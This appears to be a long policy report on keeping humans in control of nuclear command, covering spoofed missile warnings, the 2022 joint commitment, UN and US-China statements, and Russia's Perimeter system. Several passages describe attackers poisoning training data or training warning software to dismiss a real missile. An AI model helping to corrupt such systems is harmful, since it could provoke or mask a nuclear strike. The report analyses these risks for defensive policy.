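The best reply to the shared-screen objection is that a person does not have to rely on the screen. Dumbacher writes that American officials trying to verify a warning might look at satellite data for activity at known military sites, review foreign leaders' recent statements, and check foreign news and social media for accounts from people on the ground. An attacker who had spoofed two sensors would also have to make all of this evidence consistent with the false warning.

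Some of these sources are more reliable than others. Social media is easy to fill with forgeries, and in a crisis the statements of foreign leaders may make a false warning more believable. Activity at dozens of bases is much harder to fake. A telephone call to the other government could also help, if officials could reach someone there and believe them in time. Dumbacher says Washington has a hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing.

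Designers could also give software outside information, so people's advantage is probably their ability to improvise rather than their access to context. An attacker may obtain a copy of a program, learn which sources it consults and rehearse against it. It is harder to rehearse against an officer who decides on the spot to ring a radar site, or to ask why a country that has launched hundreds of missiles still has its leaders at a public event. Different officers will also think of different questions, so they are less likely to share the same blind spots than copies of a program are.

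This reply supports premise 4 only to the extent that people actually have separate sources. Suppose the person in the example could use them to stop half of all spoofs, while still passing 90% of real warnings and 10% of accidental alarms. A confirmed warning would then have about a 15% chance of being real. To reach 50%, the person would have to stop about 92% of spoofs. A little outside information would help, but not enough to make a doubtful warning a sound basis for launching.

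Waiting could help much more, because a leader who waits past the predicted moment of impact will find out whether a reported missile attack was real. No sensor or analyst can offer such a conclusive test. Dumbacher argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. That ability to retaliate later is also the strongest support for premise 5, since a state that has it loses less when somebody wrongly doubts a real warning.

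Software could also be designed to wait. Nazir and Imtiaz discuss a proposal called "default-to-delay", in which a warning system that receives unusual inputs slows the process down instead of sending a faster alert. This would work even if the operator on duty were less sceptical than Petrov. But it depends on the input looking unusual, and a skilled forger would try to make it look normal. A person can wait even when the data look normal, for instance because an attack would make no political sense.

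A person who is free to wait may still not do so. A launch-on-warning plan presses leaders to act within minutes, and a careful official with no time may do no better than a poorly designed program. The reply about waiting is therefore partly an argument for changing the plan. Waiting also helps less against a forged report that an enemy is mobilising, because there is no set moment when such a report would be proved false.

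### Which of the four jobs the argument supports

The risk of spoofing gives least support to keeping people to carry out orders. If a false warning deceives the president, the resulting order is still authentic, and the missile crew has no way to know what prompted it. An attacker might also forge an order, but authentication codes guard against that, and a machine could check them as well as a person can. There may be good reasons to keep human crews, such as the chance that someone would refuse an illegal order, but they have little to do with spoofed warnings.

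The risk of spoofing is a real but limited reason to keep the decision on nuclear use in human hands. A president can wait, ask for another source or decide that an attack is implausible. But the president also has the least time, the least direct view of the data and the greatest exposure to forged material meant for leaders. Accountability is a better reason for human control, because it would apply even if the warning system were perfectly secure.

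To make the president's judgement a better defence against deception, Dumbacher suggests requiring time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a decision. Dumbacher also proposes that future presidents confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike. Both proposals would bring in people who might not have seen the same forgery.

The case for having people interpret sensor data depends on what they can see. An operator with a separate path to the raw data could catch a forged display or a label that doesn't fit the signal, but one who sees only the program's output could not. Neither could catch a convincing fake at the sensor itself.

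Operators also cannot study thousands of tracks a month with equal care, so it makes sense for software to sort them and for operators to concentrate on those that might become warnings. But if an attacker has trained the software to dismiss a real missile, operators will have no alarm to confirm, and someone would have to sample the rejected tracks to find the missile.

The argument for human control is strongest for confirming a warning. A person can compare data from two kinds of sensor before any program merges it, call another command post, and consult intelligence from outside the warning network. Dumbacher wants the confirmation of satellite and radar warnings to remain only partly automated, and wants people on emergency conference calls to consider only verified, unaltered data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already marks reports that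 contain machine-generated material. Shanahan asks for similar disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. Such labels would help a commander notice that two apparently separate reports came from the same model.

The risk of spoofing is therefore a better argument for the broader versions of human control than for the narrow version. The narrow version would let a government automate the confirmation of warnings, the step where an independent human check would be most useful against a forgery.

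## What did the United States, Britain and France commit to in 2022, and who has joined them?

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and of the main steps that inform that decision and carry it out. They made this commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a three-page working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). No other nuclear-armed state is known to have gone as far. In 2024 China joined the United States in a narrower statement that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

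### Origin and legal status

The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five have agreed to pursue disarmament. Members usually meet every five years to review the treaty. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until August 2022, and by then Russia had invaded Ukraine.

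In January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The United States, Britain and France presented their working paper as a way to carry out that declaration. In the UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), published as the conference opened, the three governments called the paper a description of responsible practices and told Russia to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". The promise was therefore partly a way to draw a contrast with Russia, which is unlikely to have made it easier for Russia to join.

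A working paper is a submission by the states that wrote it. Nobody signs or ratifies it, and it creates no legal duty. This one has no definitions and no way to check whether the three governments keep their commitment. Human control was seventh of nine measures they suggested the conference might endorse. The conference never endorsed them, because Russia blocked the final document over passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

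The promise is therefore political, and any of the three could drop it without breaking the law, though a government that did so openly would have to explain itself to its allies and legislature. It would face less pressure if it quietly stopped following the promise, since outsiders can't see inside its command system.

### What "informing and executing" covers

In the working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers steps before a leader decides, such as interpreting sensor data and confirming a warning, and "executing" covers steps afterward, such as authenticating the order and turning the launch keys. Taken literally, the promise leaves out the decision itself. The three governments evidently assumed that a leader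 would make it, because another item on their list promises leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do.

The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment matters most for spoofing. A government that had promised only that a human would make the decision could let software confirm a forged warning before it reached the president. The 2022 wording also requires human control of that confirmation if confirming a warning counts as a critical action, which seems hard to dispute.

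Other cases are less clear. Northrop Grumman's filter was designed to sort thousands of missile tracks a month. Rejecting one track would not normally count as a critical action, but it could if an attacker had trained the filter to dismiss a certain missile. A language model that summarises intelligence for Strategic Command might also shape a nuclear decision, even if no one had thought of it as part of the nuclear system. The three governments left it to themselves to judge which actions are critical.

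The working paper also does not specify how much the person has to contribute. An operator who only passes on a program's assessment is still involved, and the paper does not require a separate source of data for checking that assessment.

The promise also applies only to nuclear use. In June 1980 a false warning led American bomber crews to start their engines. A government could automate that kind of alert without clearly breaking the promise. The same is true of dispersing mobile missiles or bombing an enemy's radar with conventional weapons, although either could make nuclear use more likely.

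The three governments gave no reason for the rule except that it was "long-standing policy". They did not mention AI, hacking or false data anywhere in the working paper. The rule appears in a section on reducing nuclear risk, where they also said they wanted to reduce misinterpretation and miscalculation. A false warning is one of many things that could cause either.

Since the three governments never tied the rule to the weaknesses of machines, it would still apply if engineers found a way to stop spoofing. But because the text doesn't state the rule's purpose, it doesn't help in deciding which actions are critical. If the purpose is to catch forgeries, comparing satellite and radar data should be among the most critical. The order and the launch matter more if the purpose is to make sure that somebody is accountable for a nuclear strike, and software could then take over much of the warning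 work.

### National policy and American law

The American version followed in October 2022 in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. It requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Including decisions to end nuclear use is a useful addition because an attacker could also forge signs that an enemy was still firing after it had stopped.

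In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, published a few weeks before the NPT conference, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. Unlike the joint working paper, this promise refers explicitly to AI, but "political control" most naturally means control by ministers, which leaves the role of the people who assess a warning largely unspecified. France's position is clearest in the joint texts, the most recent of which French diplomats delivered in October 2025 on behalf of all three countries.

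An administration can drop a commitment made in a posture review whenever it chooses, so some members of Congress tried to put the rule into law. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would require human oversight of all processes that inform and execute a nuclear launch, and would bar federal spending on fully autonomous nuclear command systems. A spending ban has practical force because officials cannot lawfully pay a contractor for something Congress has refused to fund.

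Unlike the 2022 working paper, Guerra's case for the bill discusses deception. She argues that the opacity of AI systems makes it easier for an attacker to manipulate their data, and that a corrupted input could pass through a chain of decisions uncorrected. She thinks developers can reduce the risk of poisoned training data, for example with software that looks for anomalies, and worries more about models that behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. She adds that people would need time to check the data for tampering, which could cancel out some of the speed the military wanted from AI.

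Guerra calls such a law essential but insufficient, and hopes it would also reassure China. Congress adopted a weaker measure, a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

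That wording protects against spoofed orders but much less against spoofed warnings, because it covers the execution of a decision but not the information behind it. A future administration could automate the confirmation of warnings and argue that it had complied with the act as written.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
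| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Yes |
| British Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through political leaders | Not expressly |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Not expressly |

The Trump administration has kept the broader commitment, at least in public. On 31 October 2025 it joined Britain and France in a statement, *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), that repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. Three days later the American delegate referred other governments to this statement for American views. A paragraph in a speech to a United Nations committee carries less weight inside the Pentagon than a posture review does, but the administration could easily have left out the word "informing" if it had wanted to.

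### The General Assembly's resolution of 2025

The three governments were explaining why they had just voted against a resolution on human control. Mexico had begun consulting other countries on the text in July 2025 and told them that it would create no new process and cost nothing (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December.

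The UN General Assembly's resolution is not legally binding. It demands human control over nuclear command systems as a whole, not only over critical actions. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also invites them to tell other governments how they carry out those policies, as far as their security allows. The 2022 working paper contains no such invitation.

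The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The only benefits it mentions are for nuclear disarmament, such as verifying that a state has given up its weapons. It doesn't mention better missile warning, which is what their armed forces would mainly want AI for. The objection is reasonably consistent with their 2022 promise, because they want people to control the critical steps and AI to help with them.

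Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that the nuclear powers had another motive, which was to guard against the expectations about state behaviour that even a non-binding resolution can create. The vote on a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved by 166 to 5, gives this some support. According to Klare, the United States had backed a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France were not among the five opponents, so a general dislike of the United Nations discussing military AI can't explain their objection to the nuclear text.

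Some supporters also had doubts. Australia wanted more about the opportunities AI might offer. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made its proposal much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained and called for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

Switzerland made the objection most relevant to spoofing. It voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph that warns of "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion". Its delegate argued that these words seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and that the paragraph might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

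He was right about intrusion, which does not depend on machine learning, but "exploitation" could also cover adversarial examples and poisoned training data, which do. The distinction matters more for choosing technical defences than for human control, because a human check needs independent information in either case.

The UN General Assembly also took note of promises that nuclear powers had already made. Its resolution attributed the phrase "informing and executing" to Britain and France alone, and listed the United States only under its narrower 2024 statement with China. The resolution therefore understates what the United States has promised. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026, but no report of a second resolution seems to have appeared by early December.

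### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution.

| State | Vote in December 2025 | Main reason given | Public commitment on AI and human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | Critical actions before and after the decision |
| Britain | Against | Same joint statement | Critical actions before and after the decision |
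| France | Against | Same joint statement | Critical actions before and after the decision |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other NPT nuclear powers | The decision only |
| Russia | Against | Premature, with no agreed definitions | None noted in the resolution |
| India | Abstained | None in its committee speech | None noted in the resolution |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow, and ignores differences between states | None noted in the resolution |
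| Israel | Against | None in its committee speech | None noted in the resolution |
| North Korea | Against | None in its committee speech | None noted in the resolution |

Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate told the committee that states had not agreed on what artificial intelligence or human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on the balance of nuclear forces. In a separate speech, Russia said it was interested in a substantive discussion of military AI in the relevant international forums.

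The complaint about definitions is partly fair, because "critical" is vague. But that is a better reason to negotiate definitions than to refuse to make a promise, and Russia could have defined the terms for itself. Russia's published nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president. Moscow would therefore seem to give up little by saying that software will not make that decision, unless it wants to keep its options open in case the president is dead.

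India and Pakistan each have a command authority led by the prime minister, and India's published doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise a nuclear strike. These rules amount to human control in the narrow sense, but they were written without AI in mind and do not prevent a government from automating the warnings its leaders receive.

According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan argued that the resolution ignored risks from AI outside nuclear command systems. This is a reasonable point, given that Pakistan's air force went on high alert in 2008 after a hoax telephone call. Pakistan also said the resolution overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

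Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on who controls them. North Korea set out its policy in a law of September 2022, which gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces but also calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may mean that officers would carry out a plan approved in advance, with no machine making the choice. Either way, a false report of an attack on the leadership would be especially dangerous, because North Korean forces are supposed to respond at once.

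### The appeal by parties to the nuclear ban treaty

The latest call for human control came from states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from having them. Its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Speakers at a related forum warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

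On 4 December the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They cited the risks of building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command systems, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

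The boycott was unsurprising because the United States, Britain and France had said in their October 2025 statement that they do not support the ban treaty and that it does not change their legal obligations. The appeal therefore does not bind any of the states it addresses.

Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and that France had expanded compensation for people harmed by French tests. Both governments may have had domestic reasons to act when they did. Campaigners and victims can also see whether a government pays compensation, but no outsider can see whether a person still confirms a missile warning.

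## What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024, and what has followed?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report. The agreement covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that a leader would base it on and that an adversary would try to falsify. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not publicly linked either step to nuclear weapons.

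### How the statement came about

Earlier, in May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a commitment from China and Russia to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, like the one the United States, Britain and France had already made. On 14 May, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks devoted to AI, which Biden and Xi had arranged at Woodside, California, the previous November. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement.

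China was even more reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first because their arsenals are far larger. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the Lima agreement a "big victory" for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear talks.

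At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a document on military AI that called for human control of nuclear use, among many other things. A reporter in Lima asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Beijing had since changed its position. According to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan would not speak for China and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

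China may not have changed its mind very much. The Seoul document covered military AI in general, so China could have refused it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. In Lima it had to accept only one sentence on the subject, which its diplomats had negotiated in advance. China had also already argued, in a 2021 paper for the United Nations, that people should keep control of weapon systems that use AI.

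### What each government published

In its readout, or summary of the meeting, the White House wrote that Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published its own readout, and the leaders did not sign anything.

This sentence doesn't mention AI. Its meaning comes from the sentences around it, which are about AI safety and developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Taken literally, it applies to any machine, however simple, that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

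The official readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons. But it omits the need to address the risks of AI systems and the sentence on military AI. Both points appear in a second text published the same day by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The omission was probably an editing choice, since the ministry is unlikely to have published points that Xi had rejected.

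The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the American and Chinese readouts and found that the American one largely repeated the previous year's. It considered the sentence on nuclear weapons the one notable development.

Biden and Xi disagreed sharply about hacking at the same meeting where they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on American civilian infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence for them and that China was itself a victim. Neither government reported a promise to stay out of the other's nuclear command systems, which would have addressed the danger of intrusion more directly than the agreement on human control but would have been hard to check.

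### Narrower than the 2022 commitment

The Lima sentence does not cover the steps that inform a decision or those that carry it out. The Biden administration had used broader wording a few weeks earlier, in October 2024, when it barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The 2022 commitment with Britain and France has similar wording.

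A state could therefore comply with the Lima statement even if software confirmed a forged warning and recommended retaliation, as long as a leader accepted the recommendation. Like the 2022 commitment, the statement doesn't cover putting forces on alert or dispersing missiles. Unlike the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, it doesn't mention decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. Neither government defined "human control".

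It isn't clear who wanted the narrow wording, because neither government has published a record of the negotiations. China had a plausible reason to want it, since a promise about the steps that inform a decision might have restricted its work on faster missile warning or invited questions about that work. But the Americans may not have pressed hard for more, with Biden about to leave office. Sullivan said that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles.

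### A first step, or a promise that cost nothing?

When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not think anyone had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything about nuclear weapons or AI. He thought the statement gave them a foundation for working on both.

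Sullivan also distinguished the agreement from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He called the agreement nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. By that definition, false warnings would be an obvious subject for a second agreement. Sullivan was careful not to predict one, and said further steps would depend partly on China.

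The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) also saw some progress, listing the agreement among the notable outcomes of a meeting from which people had expected little.

Sullivan's own answer supports the argument that the statement required no concessions. If neither government was planning to let AI decide on nuclear use, neither gave anything up by saying that it wouldn't. Neither had to change its forces, cancel a programme or let anyone inspect its command system. The statement is also poor evidence of what either government is doing, because a government secretly building an automatic launch system would have been just as willing to make it.

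Even a promise that was easy to make can make a later change of policy harder, since an official who proposed automating the decision would have to argue against the leader's public position. Other governments can refer to the promise, as the UN General Assembly did in its 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear command. China abstained on that resolution, so it evidently did not see the Lima statement as a reason to support wider demands for human control.

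The statement could also reassure each side a little by giving its military some reason to doubt that the rival has connected early warning to an automatic launch system. It offers less reassurance about the rival's warning software, which could be making mistakes without either leader knowing.

The statement seems to have been a real first step, but an easy one, so its value depended mainly on what came next. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would implement the agreement on AI.

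### The Washington summit of September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would be by November. The Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November.

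Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But when reporters asked about the term, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to the ministry's record, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). China kept using "AI" in its own texts. The choice of term hardly matters, but the difference is a reason not to treat one government's account of an agreement as proof of what the other accepted.

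Neither version of the AI agreement mentions nuclear weapons. Xinhua's full list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions them only in the leaders' agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop them.

The incident channel could still help prevent some kinds of escalation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by mistake, for example, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and not preparation for an attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had deliberately broken in might say the same thing. Officials would also need a way to authenticate messages, or an adversary could forge one.

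The governments have published few details about the channel. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

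A less publicised agreement from the same summit may be more useful in the event of a false missile warning. Xinhua reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government appears to have announced that they have concluded it. Officers trying to confirm a warning would want to reach someone who knew where the other side's missiles were, and an office set up to discuss AI models might not know.

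Trump and Xi also differed in how they spoke about AI. At the summit, Xi said people must ensure that its development was "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed new guardrails. Xi's phrase is broader than the Lima statement and would cover missile-warning software, but it is too general to show what a person in a warning centre would have to check.

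Analysts didn't expect much from the summit's AI agreements in the short term. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which she thought made aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

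### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent set out the administration's aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Both aims could apply to nuclear warning, but the newspaper does not report that he mentioned it.

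Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Their report presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. It says Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence but doesn't mention nuclear weapons or military AI.

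Trump took a harder line on international rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggests Trump and Xi agreed on some limits, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" isn't in the Xinhua report.

The next day Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

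If Bessent's account is accurate, this agreement is broader than the Lima statement in that it would cover major conventional strikes. This matters because a false report seems more likely to provoke a conventional strike than a nuclear one. A nuclear launch would presumably count as a major military action too, although Bessent did not say so.

In another way, the agreement is weaker, because being "involved" in a decision requires less than controlling it. The phrase "military decisions that SI makes" also seems to allow for AI making some decisions, and it is unclear what would count as "major". An officer who approved a strike because of a forged video would still be involved, and Bessent's version, like the Lima statement, doesn't require anyone to check the information behind a decision.

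China does not appear to have confirmed his account. Its silence is not a denial, since the first Chinese readout from Lima in 2024 also left out a point about military AI that both leaders had accepted. But the Chinese foreign ministry added that point the same day, while no fuller Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting seems to have appeared by early December. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

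| Text or account | What it covers | Does it mention nuclear weapons in connection with AI? | Who has stated it publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments |
| Washington outcomes, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | No | Both governments, in slightly different words |
| Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | No | China |
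| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | No | The United States |

None of these 2026 texts repeats the Lima sentence or extends it to warning or advice, but that doesn't mean either government has dropped it. The Trump administration restated the broader 2022 commitment in October 2025, and Xi's remarks on human control are consistent with what he accepted in Lima. The two governments have not announced the second step that Sullivan hoped for.

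### The dialogue and the G20 summit in December

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met, because the two governments have not said what counts as a meeting. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This may be why both governments then referred to a "next" exchange. Bessent said on 10 November that the United States had established the dialogue and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so officials could count that as the November exchange. No separate session of experts seems to have been reported by 5 December.

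Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to address unresolved trade issues, including tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", according to 杨 and 王. The plan could cover nuclear risks or military AI, but neither government has said it will.

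## What could lead a state to automate a launch decision anyway?

Some leaders may see the human decision as the weakest part of nuclear command, because an enemy could kill them or cut their communications before they gave an order. One remedy is pre-delegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to launch. Another is a dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation with little or no human decision if an attack kills or isolates the leadership. The Soviet Union built something close to a dead hand, two American analysts have suggested building one, and North Korea has put automatic retaliation into law.

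### Perimeter

The Soviet system, Perimeter, was part of a plan to absorb an attack before responding to it. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that when early warning detects an attack, the leadership can issue a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it allows command posts to transmit a launch order later. The posts then wait for that order. If none comes, a reserve post can issue one, but only if it has lost contact with the leadership and has positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

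Perimeter delivers the launch order if other links have failed. Its rockets fly across the country broadcasting the order, and surviving silo missiles launch without any action by their crews. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs a test on 13 November 1984. The Soviet general staff sent a message that allowed a radio station near Moscow to act alone. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

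Accounts differ on how much the people in the system decided. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while automatic equipment detected the explosions and composed the order. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) cites Podvig's description of rockets that launch only on a human order from a command post. Both accounts include a human step, but Podvig doubts that it adds much. If an officer turns a key just because a red light has come on, a wire from the light to the key could do nearly the same job.

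Soviet planners considered removing that step. According to The Insider, one early design would have launched the command rockets automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. They abandoned it because they might have been unable to stop the process. An enemy who cut communications would also have blocked the order to stop. A 1985 Communist Party document shows that the system was not running automatically then. It contains a complaint that a proposal for an automatic mode was getting too little attention. Even under that proposal, the leadership would have switched the mode on only in a crisis.

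An attacker would find it hard to trigger this procedure with false data. A forged satellite warning might produce a preliminary command, but the attacker would also have to cut off communications with the leadership and imitate nuclear explosions, which the system detected through radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. In this respect Perimeter is safer than launch on warning. It would be less safe if leaders issued the preliminary command at the start of a crisis, because a single real explosion, whoever caused it, might then trigger the procedure if communications had also failed.

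Two men who worked on Perimeter told *Wired* magazine that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their interviews, in which one said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This purpose also helps explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret. Perimeter could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders.

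Perimeter still exists. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The Danish investigative outlet Danwatch worked with The Sunday Times and the Russian Dossier Center on *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026). It reported that between 2018 and 2024, Russia bought enough steel for three Eiffel towers, and more than 600 kilometres of cable, for a command bunker in the Urals. A retired general who took part in the upgrade wrote in 2026 that the bunker was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike.

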